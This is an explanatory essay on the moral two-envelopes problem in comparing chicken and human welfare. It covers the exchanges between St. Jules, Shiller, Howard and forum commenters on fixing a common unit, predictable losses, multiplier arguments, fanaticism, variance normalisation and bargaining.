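For duties, the assumption depends on the kind of comparison that St. Jules was trying to avoid. Immanuel Kant held that we owe duties directly only to rational beings. Tom Regan and Christine Korsgaard developed similar theories that protect animals. If they extended Kant's reasons to more creatures, a chicken may have a claim of the same kind as a human's. If they introduced different reasons, those could be much weaker than Kant's or impossible to compare with them. St. Jules left this open, so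 the figure of 0.005 is much better supported for pain than for duty.

### Minds within minds, and rival views of consciousness

The argument from experience covers only the experience people are aware of. A brain might also contain conscious parts whose feelings the person can't report. St. Jules would fix the welfare that a person can access and count any hidden subsystems as additional beings. This can favour humans considerably. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a brain contains one conscious system for every 221 million neurons, roughly the number a chicken has, and otherwise contains only one. A chicken has one system in either case, but a human would have about 389 in the first case, so the expected number for a human is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 389, or about 40. If each system matters as much as the welfare the person can report, the chicken's weight relative to the whole human falls to about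 a fortieth of what it was.

A brain without one of its neurons would presumably still be conscious, so one could count it as a separate mind from the whole, and do the same for every other neuron, or even every electron. The number of overlapping minds might then grow exponentially with brain size. Even a small probability of this could make a single whale outweigh all living humans, which St. Jules thought absurd. He was already fairly confident that both the whole brain and the slightly smaller one were conscious, which left only the moral question of whether to count them twice. He refused to let a tiny probability of such a view decide the comparison. He took more seriously the empirical possibility that the number of subsystems grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, but thought it unlikely because of how animal brains combine information, as he had already told Shulman.

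He found the approach less convincing when he applied it to other disputes. Realists about phenomenal consciousness believe that experience has private, indescribable qualities. Illusionists believe that consciousness exists but that introspection misleads us into thinking it has such qualities. The philosopher François Kammerer argued that if these qualities would give pain its moral importance, it would be an amazing coincidence for pain to be just as bad without them. One can reply that both sides judge the same burn to be bad, whatever it turns out to be. But a realist may value the private quality itself and see the judgement as only an effect of it. The two sides then have no common unit to fix, though theories within each camp can still share one.

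A similar difficulty arises between total utilitarianism, which counts the welfare of everyone who might exist, and person-affecting views, which focus on how things go for people who exist anyway. Stefan Riedener proposed treating the reasons to benefit existing people as equally strong on both views. Since total utilitarianism adds reasons to create new people, averaging across the two views then tends to favour it. St. Jules objected that someone with a person-affecting view may care that things go well for people by their own standards, and may deny that the total utilitarian is describing the same reason. Comparing the two views then requires choosing one side's account of what matters, which brings back the two-envelopes problem.

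### Shiller's defence of the project

In October 2024, after discussions with St. Jules, Fischer and others, Shiller asked whether any of this undermined the Moral Weight Project. He separated three difficulties that people tend to treat as one.

The pinning problem, the mistake behind the envelopes puzzle, is treating a shifting unit as if it were constant. But a shifting unit is sometimes appropriate. Shiller imagines Spencer, who cares only about how much money he gets relative to Trish. He would rather have $2 when she has $1 than $500 when she has $1,000. If Trish takes one envelope, Spencer should take the other, because it holds 1.25 times her amount on average and he measures his money against hers.

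The ratio incorporation problem is how to revise estimates of two values after learning the ratio between them. Suppose a donor believes that a tuberculosis charity does five times as much good as one that removes lead, then learns from an infallible source that the true figure is ten. The donor could raise their estimate of the first charity, lower their estimate of the second, or do some of each. These revisions lead to different expected values, as Shiller's other example of two charities showed.

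Shiller used the term "metric locality" to mean that two scales may have no common measure. For example, nobody can say how many euros equal 80 degrees Fahrenheit. It makes more sense to ask whether Nigel Richards is better at Scrabble than Magnus Carlsen is at chess, but it isn't clear that this question has an answer. We can easily convert between Celsius and Fahrenheit because we know that they agree at −40 degrees and that 100 Celsius degrees cover the same range as 180 Fahrenheit degrees. We may have no such information about two rival moral theories.

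Shiller's solution was to give every model in the project the same two fixed points. Zero is the value of not existing as a subject of welfare, and 1 is the value of a human's capacity for welfare. A value of 0.3 then means the same in each model, provided that the models measure value in equal steps. Because the human stays at 1, new evidence about the ratio between human and animal welfare changes only the animal's number. Like St. Jules, Shiller justified holding the human at 1 by introspection, arguing that someone with a migraine should not feel any better or worse on learning the true ratio of human to chicken suffering.

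Introspection supports fixing the human unit better when the unit is a migraine than when it is a welfare range. Few people have felt anything near the worst pain or the greatest pleasure possible for a human, and a theory could change how much worse the worst pain is than a migraine without changing the migraine itself. Shiller admitted that our access to our own feelings is somewhat mysterious, and treated our access to the range as an assumption that enough people share for the project's purposes.

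The project could use one scale because it assumed hedonism throughout. Its models differed in how they used brain size or behaviour to estimate an animal's feelings, but they all treated those feelings as what mattered. One model did rest on the moral claim that some pleasures are higher than others, but Shiller said removing it would make little difference to the results. He acknowledged that many people reject hedonism. The team had chosen it because it was workable and, in their view, close enough to the truth to capture an important part of what matters.

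He thought one could go somewhat beyond it. A hypothetical theory called hedonism+ values pleasure and pain exactly as hedonism does, and for the same reasons, but also values personal autonomy. Since both theories value pain in the same way, a unit of pain can serve as their common measure. If a certain gain in autonomy would justify three units of pain under hedonism+, that gain is worth three units.

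In a reader's example, there is a 50% chance that hedonism is true. If it is, an animal charity does 500 units of good and a global health charity does 1. If it is false, the figures are 1 and 1,000. The averages are 250.5 for animals and 500.5 for global health. Shiller replied that someone who rejects hedonism because human flourishing also matters has no reason to think less of the animals' pain. The animal charity should then keep its 500 units in both cases, which makes the averages almost equal, at 500 and 500.5. But the method works only for theories that value pain for the same reasons, and Shiller did not claim that it could cover Kantian views.

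### When the facts may not settle what suffering is

Everything so far assumes that there is a fact about how much a chicken suffers. Shulman and Tomasik suggested to Shiller that there may not be. On their view, as he understood it, to call a state suffering is partly to say that it matters, and the physical facts don't settle which states count as suffering. Tomasik's essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, gives the extreme case of someone wondering whether the interactions of atoms involve suffering. Learning more physics might not help, because how much to care about electrons and protons is partly a moral question. If the same is true of a chicken's brain, then the project's models are rival moral views after all, and Tomasik's warning against averaging such views applies.

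The objection also applies to St. Jules's argument. He asks whether other animals have what we have when we are in pain, or something like it. A fish's state might share some of the functions of human pain and lack others. Even if we know exactly which functions it shares and have fixed the value of our own pain, we still have to decide whether the fish's state is similar enough to count, and for how much.

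Shiller answered that the view was more plausible for insects than for chickens. He thought we could be reasonably confident that insects lack the robust natural kind of mental state that underlies human consciousness, so there may be no plain fact about whether their states belong with ours. If chickens do have that kind of state, the facts can settle more of the question for them. This supports the estimate for chickens but leaves in doubt the figures for the smallest animals, whose numbers can most easily dominate a budget.

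He also suggested that the welfare ranges themselves could reflect the lack of a definite answer. In the running example, if one acceptable way of drawing the line makes a chicken count equally with a human and another makes it count 1/100 as much, it might be more honest to report both numbers than to average them to 0.505. The project had not attempted this because it aimed to produce precise weights. Shulman went further and suggested that there may be nothing underlying an animal's capacity for welfare except the sort of traits the project counted, in which case those traits don't indicate a hidden quantity. Shiller replied that this would be a problem with the project's foundations and aims, not its methodology. That is true, but a donor who wanted to know how much a chicken counts would still have no answer.

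Even where there is a fact to find, a trait may be better evidence of feelings in some animals than in others. Play may be stronger evidence about the feelings of a chicken, whose nervous system and ancestry are closer to ours, than about those of a fruit fly. The project set aside such differences to keep the work manageable, and Shiller advised caution about its results for species very distant from us. He would not endorse simply extending the method to non-biological systems.

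## Objections to the human unit, and the replies (2024–2026)

An intelligent alien, unlike a chicken, could object to being measured in human units. In the comments on *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller's defence of the project, a forum member writing as titotal imagined two human travellers who meet two aliens about as advanced as they are. An accident sends one human and one alien flying off in different directions, and the remaining two can rescue only one of them. The lost human is slightly closer, so rescuing the human is slightly more likely to succeed.

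Suppose that moral worth depends only on the number of neurons. The remaining human thinks there is a 50% chance that aliens have as many neurons as humans, a 25% chance that they have a tenth as many and a 25% chance that they have ten times as many. In human units, an alien is then worth

0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.025,

so the human should save the alien. The remaining alien does the same calculation in alien units, values a human at 3.025 aliens and wants to save the human. Titotal thought this was clearly wrong. The two are in the same position, so they should count both lives equally and save whoever is closer. If the method fails for aliens, titotal added, it is probably failing for chickens and elephants too.

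Shiller replied that the two are not in the same position, because each knows what its own experience is like and neither knows the other's evidence. He also described a bet in which a $1 ticket pays $0.10, $1 or $10 with the same probabilities as before, so it is worth $3.025 on average. The ticket is still a good buy if its payout depends on the ratio of alien to human neurons. Shiller then replaced the dollars with lives and asked where in this sequence titotal would stop. It is reasonable to stop at the switch to lives. With dollars, the alien could buy a matching ticket on the inverse ratio, and both buyers would profit on average at the seller's expense. With lives there is no seller. Whenever saving the alien instead of the human preserves more neurons, the opposite choice preserves fewer by the same amount, so the two exchanges can't both be improvements.

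St. Jules replied instead that humans value suffering as they know it, while aliens value their own version of it, which may not be quite the same thing. He compared their disagreement to one between a hedonist and someone who cares about satisfying preferences, and saw nothing paradoxical in it. But this reply doesn't work for titotal's example, in which both sides count neurons. The example also weakens Shiller's appeal to inner evidence, since nobody can feel how many neurons they have.

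The same difficulty can arise between two people. A commenter on St. Jules's post pointed out that humans may differ in how intensely they feel. If a stranger's pain is equally likely to be twice or half as intense as one's own, its expected intensity is 1.25 times one's own. An altruist would then accept 12 units of pain to spare a stranger something that would cause the altruist 10. A society of altruists who all reasoned this way would make themselves worse off overall. St. Jules largely agreed, but still thought it defensible to start from one's own experience, with several reference points.

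### Predictable losses

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Shiller's post, argued that someone who reasons this way is certain to lose money. In Finnveden's example, a person has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. They think an alien may count half as much as a human, the same, or twice as much, and they have no reason to favour either species, so they agree to help humans instead of aliens in return for a penny. When they start to have experiences again, they set the value of those experiences at 1, whatever they are like. They then find that the alien is worth more than 1 on average and pay two pennies to switch back, which leaves them with a predictable loss of one penny.

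A commenter named Owen made a similar argument under St. Jules's post. In Owen's example, two people think that bednets are equally likely to be twice as good as deworming or half as good. One studies bednets and the other studies deworming. Each ends up with a firm estimate of the programme they studied and, holding that estimate fixed, values the other programme 1.25 times as highly. Studying has also made each of them 10% more effective in their own field, but 1.25 is more than 1.1, so both switch. If bednets do b units of good and deworming does d, they achieve b + d together after switching, but would have achieved 1.1(b + d) by staying. Before starting, they would have wanted to promise not to switch. Owen argued that a single person about to flip a coin to decide which programme to study should want to make the same promise.

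St. Jules was willing to accept this result for humans and aliens, who could avoid the waste by trading. He compared them to people who try apples and oranges for the first time and then pay more for whichever they prefer. Owen answered that taste in fruit is a preference, whereas the two researchers want the same thing and have different evidence. St. Jules agreed that the researchers could share their evidence, but nobody can yet show an alien what human suffering is like. He was reluctant to make a promise he knew he would later regret, but he saw some appeal in it, because he would know that he could have gathered other evidence that would have favored not switching.

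Shiller answered Finnveden by examining the person's prior, meaning the probability they give to each value that human and alien experience might have before learning about either. Suppose each could be worth N or N/2, and one is worth twice the other. If the person finds that human experience is worth N, then alien experience must be worth N/2, and they have no reason to switch. For the alien to look better whatever the person finds, its possible values must extend further, for instance up to 2N if the human's stop at N. But then the alien was the better choice from the beginning, and the person would not have given it up for a penny. The alternative is to give every possible value a probability of zero, which leads to predictable losses for unrelated reasons.

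A reader of St. Jules's post on LessWrong, a related forum, illustrated this with ten equally likely pairs of envelopes, holding $1 and $2, $2 and $4, and so on up to $512 and $1,024. A player who finds $1 should switch. A player who finds any amount from $2 to $512 gains a quarter of it on average by switching. But a player who finds $1,024 loses $512 by switching, which cancels the gains from all the other cases. Someone who always switches therefore gains nothing on average, and a sensible player keeps the $1,024. In the same way, people whose experiences turned out to be near the top of what they had thought possible should favour humans.

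Finnveden accepted that a prior would solve the problem, but said he had never seen anyone use one. He argued that if Shiller was relying on this defence, Shiller should have asked readers how good or bad they would have expected conscious experience to be, and told them to compare that with their own experience. About half of them should then find that their experience matters more than they expected, and should treat this as important evidence in favour of humans. Finnveden suspected that nobody had tried this because it doesn't make sense. Like Tomasik, he thought that how much to value humans and animals was an ethical question, and that there was no common unit to have a prior over.

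This is a serious problem for Shiller, who answered the charge of irrationality by relying on an unspecified prior. It is less serious for St. Jules, who doubted that any non-arbitrary prior exists and denied that humans need one. People experience pain before they develop theories about it, so they are never in the position Finnveden described. A person who had lost their memory but knew they were human could also work out what they would later believe, and would favour the alien from the start. St. Jules said that an AI, however, might have to think about welfare without having felt anything, and could use a moral parliament or another method that doesn't require a common unit.

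He also considered someone who remembers stubbing a toe but doesn't know whether they are human or alien. They can set the value of that stubbed toe at 1 in either case. Suppose they are equally likely to be either, and the other species is equally likely to feel twice or half as much. A stubbed toe is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.125 for a human and the same for an alien, so the person should favour neither. This is the symmetrical answer titotal wanted, but once the person learns which species they belong to, they value a stubbed toe in the other species at 1.25 again.

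### The missing ratio

Will Howard, a developer of the Effective Altruism Forum, had once accepted the argument from direct experience. In February 2024 he explained why he no longer did, even if all the theories under consideration agree that only pleasure and pain matter. He imagined a robot without feelings that learns about pain by interviewing people. It could discover that breaking an arm is ten times as bad as stubbing a toe. But if God told it that a stubbed toe was worth −1 unit of welfare, or −1/1,000, neither number would surprise it. Howard argued that theories of welfare likewise predict how experiences compare, but not their absolute amounts of welfare. He concluded that we can't infer from the pain we feel how much pain humans would feel if a different theory were true.

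To compare a chicken with a human, we then need to know how much human welfare is worth on one theory relative to the other. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities of two theories, H1 and C1 the value of a human's and a chicken's welfare on the first, and H2 and C2 their value on the second. Howard's formula for the chicken's weight is

E(C)/E(H) = (p1·H1·(C1/H1) + p2·H2·(C2/H2)) / (p1·H1 + p2·H2).

Write r for H2/H1. In the running example, the two theories are equally likely, and a chicken counts as much as a human on theory 1 and 1/100 as much on theory 2. The formula becomes

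(1 + 0.01r) / (1 + r).

| r | What it assumes | Chicken's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human welfare is worth the same on both theories | 0.505 |
| 10 | Human welfare is worth ten times as much on theory 2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | Chicken welfare is worth the same on both theories | 0.02 |

Choosing the human unit sets r at 1, and choosing the chicken unit sets it at 100. For any given r, a human's worth in chickens is the reciprocal of a chicken's worth in humans, so the contradiction disappears once someone states r. The LessWrong reader reached the same conclusion and noted that giving a theory larger values has the same effect as giving it a higher probability. Here, setting r at 100 has the same effect on the chicken's weight as raising the probability of theory 2 from 50% to 99%.

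Howard thought r was 1 in many cases, including Karnofsky's, because the view that chickens barely feel anything implies nothing unusual about humans. He disagreed with St. Jules about the reason, and about some other cases. Suppose two theories agree on the minimum number of neurons a creature needs to feel anything, but welfare grows in proportion to the number of neurons on the first theory and to the square of that number on the second. If the minimum is 221 million neurons, the number a chicken has, then a human has about 389 times the minimum. Howard thought it reasonable to conclude that human welfare is 389 times greater on the second theory than on the first. r would then be 389, and the second theory would largely determine the chicken's weight.

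St. Jules would keep r at 1 even here, because both theories are meant to explain the same human pain. He asked whether Howard would raise the same objection about gravity. Newton's theory and Einstein's describe it very differently, but physicists can compare them through the observations that both explain. St. Jules doubted that all theories of welfare could share a scale, but he thought closely related ones could. Howard replied that he was still working through the mathematics and might end up agreeing.

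The disagreement is about what people learn from feeling a pain. Suppose a chicken's pain is worth 1 on both theories, while a human's is worth 1 on the first and 100 on the second. If people could feel the absolute amount, they would learn which theory was true by burning a hand, and would then know whether a chicken was worth 1 or 0.01 of a human. If they can't, the burn doesn't help them choose between the theories, and the chicken's average value stays at about 0.02 of the human's. St. Jules rejects the starting supposition because he holds the value of the burn constant across theories. His argument is persuasive when two theories explain the same experience, but it gives no value for r when they differ on what makes the experience matter.

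### When the value of helping people varies too

The disagreement about r had practical consequences in an October 2024 forum debate over whether to fund animal welfare or global health. Supporters of animal welfare often argued that, on some unusual but reasonable assumptions, it did more than 100 times as much good per dollar as global health. They concluded that anyone who gave those assumptions at least a 1% chance should switch to funding animal welfare, even if it achieved nothing otherwise. One contributor called this a multiplier argument and showed how it can go wrong.

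Suppose two options, A and B, are each equally likely to produce 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, independently of each other. There is a 25% chance that B is 1,000 times as good as A, a 50% chance that they are equally good, and a 25% chance that B is 1/1,000 as good. The expected difference between them is zero, but the expected ratio of B to A is about 250.5, which makes B look far better. The ratio is misleading because A does the most good in the cases where switching to B would be a mistake.

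The contributor accepted that a multiplier argument works if A's value is the same on every assumption, as fixing the human unit is supposed to ensure. But the contributor was not a hedonist and didn't think this held for saving lives. They had little idea whether the people they helped save would experience more pleasure than suffering, but were much more confident that those people wanted to live. If only pleasure and pain mattered, most of their reason for giving to global health would disappear. The example in which global health beats animal welfare by 500.5 to 250.5 came from this post.

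Shiller's revised version holds the value of pain fixed and lets the value of helping a person vary from 1 to 1,000. The animal charity keeps its 500 units on both views, and the result is almost a tie. If we fix the value of helping a person at 1 on both views, the animal charity is worth 500 on one and 0.5 on the other, so on average it is worth about 250 times as much as helping a person. Both calculations use a human unit, but the unit is a human pain in the first and everything that the global health charity does for a person in the second.

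The tie also depends on how much human flourishing is worth on the non-hedonist view. If that view valued global health at 100 units instead of 1,000, animal welfare would come out ahead, 500 units to 50.5. Shiller doubted that flourishing could vastly outweigh suffering, because most people regard suffering as one of the main things that matter. St. Jules questioned whether caring about people's wish to live, as the contributor did, favoured humans at all, since animals may also have strong desires and there may be no fact about whose are stronger.

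### Fanaticism and methods without a common unit

A commenter named Linch asked Shiller what would stop a theory that valued virtue 10,000 times as much as pleasure from dominating the expected value. Even if the theory had only a 1% chance of being true, virtue would have an expected value 100 times that of pleasure. This did not trouble Shiller, who thought that a theory should have more influence on an expected value if it includes reasons that other theories lack, and that people who dislike the result should use another way of deciding under moral uncertainty.

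Owen worried that insects, single cells and artificial minds with far greater capacities than ours could similarly dominate the calculation when humans are the unit. In June 2025, a commenter linked to St. Jules's post in a discussion of cost-effectiveness estimates that included very small animals (soil nematodes, mites and springtails).

St. Jules agreed that his method was vulnerable to fanaticism, but blamed the practice of maximizing expected value regardless of risk. He preferred to divide resources into buckets according to attitudes to risk, ways of adding up welfare and views of what makes a life go well. In practice, he thought, this might roughly mean one bucket for humans, one for mammals and birds, and others for progressively wider groups, up to one for the view that almost everything is conscious. Unlike the worldviews in Karnofsky's scheme, these buckets would be defined in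 large part by the level of risk accepted in each.

St. Jules argued that donors who refuse to help chickens because of the risk must apply the same standard to humans. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 1% chance that chickens count as much as humans and a 99% chance that they count for nothing. If the donor rejects those odds, they should also reject a project to help humans that has a 1% chance of success. They could still fund many such human projects at once, provided the results were independent. With 1,000 projects, about ten would succeed on average, and the chance that all would fail is less than 1 in 20,000. Funding 1,000 chicken projects would not spread the risk in this way, because there would still be a 99% chance that none of them did any good.

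St. Jules also noted that people who choose by median value avoid the two-envelopes problem, because the median of an inverted ratio is the reciprocal of the original median. If a chicken's median weight is 0.332 humans, a human's median weight is about 3 chickens. But choosing by median may ignore a 49% chance of a benefit, however large the benefit is.

Variance normalisation divides each theory's values by their standard deviation, as DanielLC suggested in 2009. This means r is calculated from the available options and doesn't have to be chosen. But it shares a weakness with the zero-one rule, because a chicken's weight depends on how many chickens are at stake. In the running example, r is 10 if a donor can help one human, help ten chickens or do nothing, and about 100 if there are a hundred chickens instead of ten.

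Some philosophers have proposed normalisation as a remedy for fanaticism, but others dispute that it works. A theory can still dominate if it gives value to very few options. Suppose there are 100 million options, and a theory with a 1% chance of being true gives one of them a value of 1 and the rest 0. That option is then 10,000 standard deviations better than any other. A second theory, with a 99% chance of being true, gives half the options a value of 1 and the rest 0, a difference of only 2 standard deviations. If the second theory gives the first theory's top option a 0, that option still ranks highest overall, because its probability-weighted advantage under the first theory is 100 standard deviations and its disadvantage under the second is 1.98.

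Bargaining avoids r. In one standard version, representatives of the theories choose the agreement with the largest product of their gains over what each would get without one. Multiplying one theory's values by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000, so the choice doesn't change. If a budget could help either one human or ten chickens, and nobody gets anything without an agreement, the representatives of the two theories in the running example split the money equally. If it could help fifty chickens instead of ten, 99% would go to chickens. But if each side could spend half the budget as it liked without an agreement, neither would give up any of its half, and the split would stay equal. The result therefore depends on what happens if they fail to agree, which someone has to decide before the bargaining begins.
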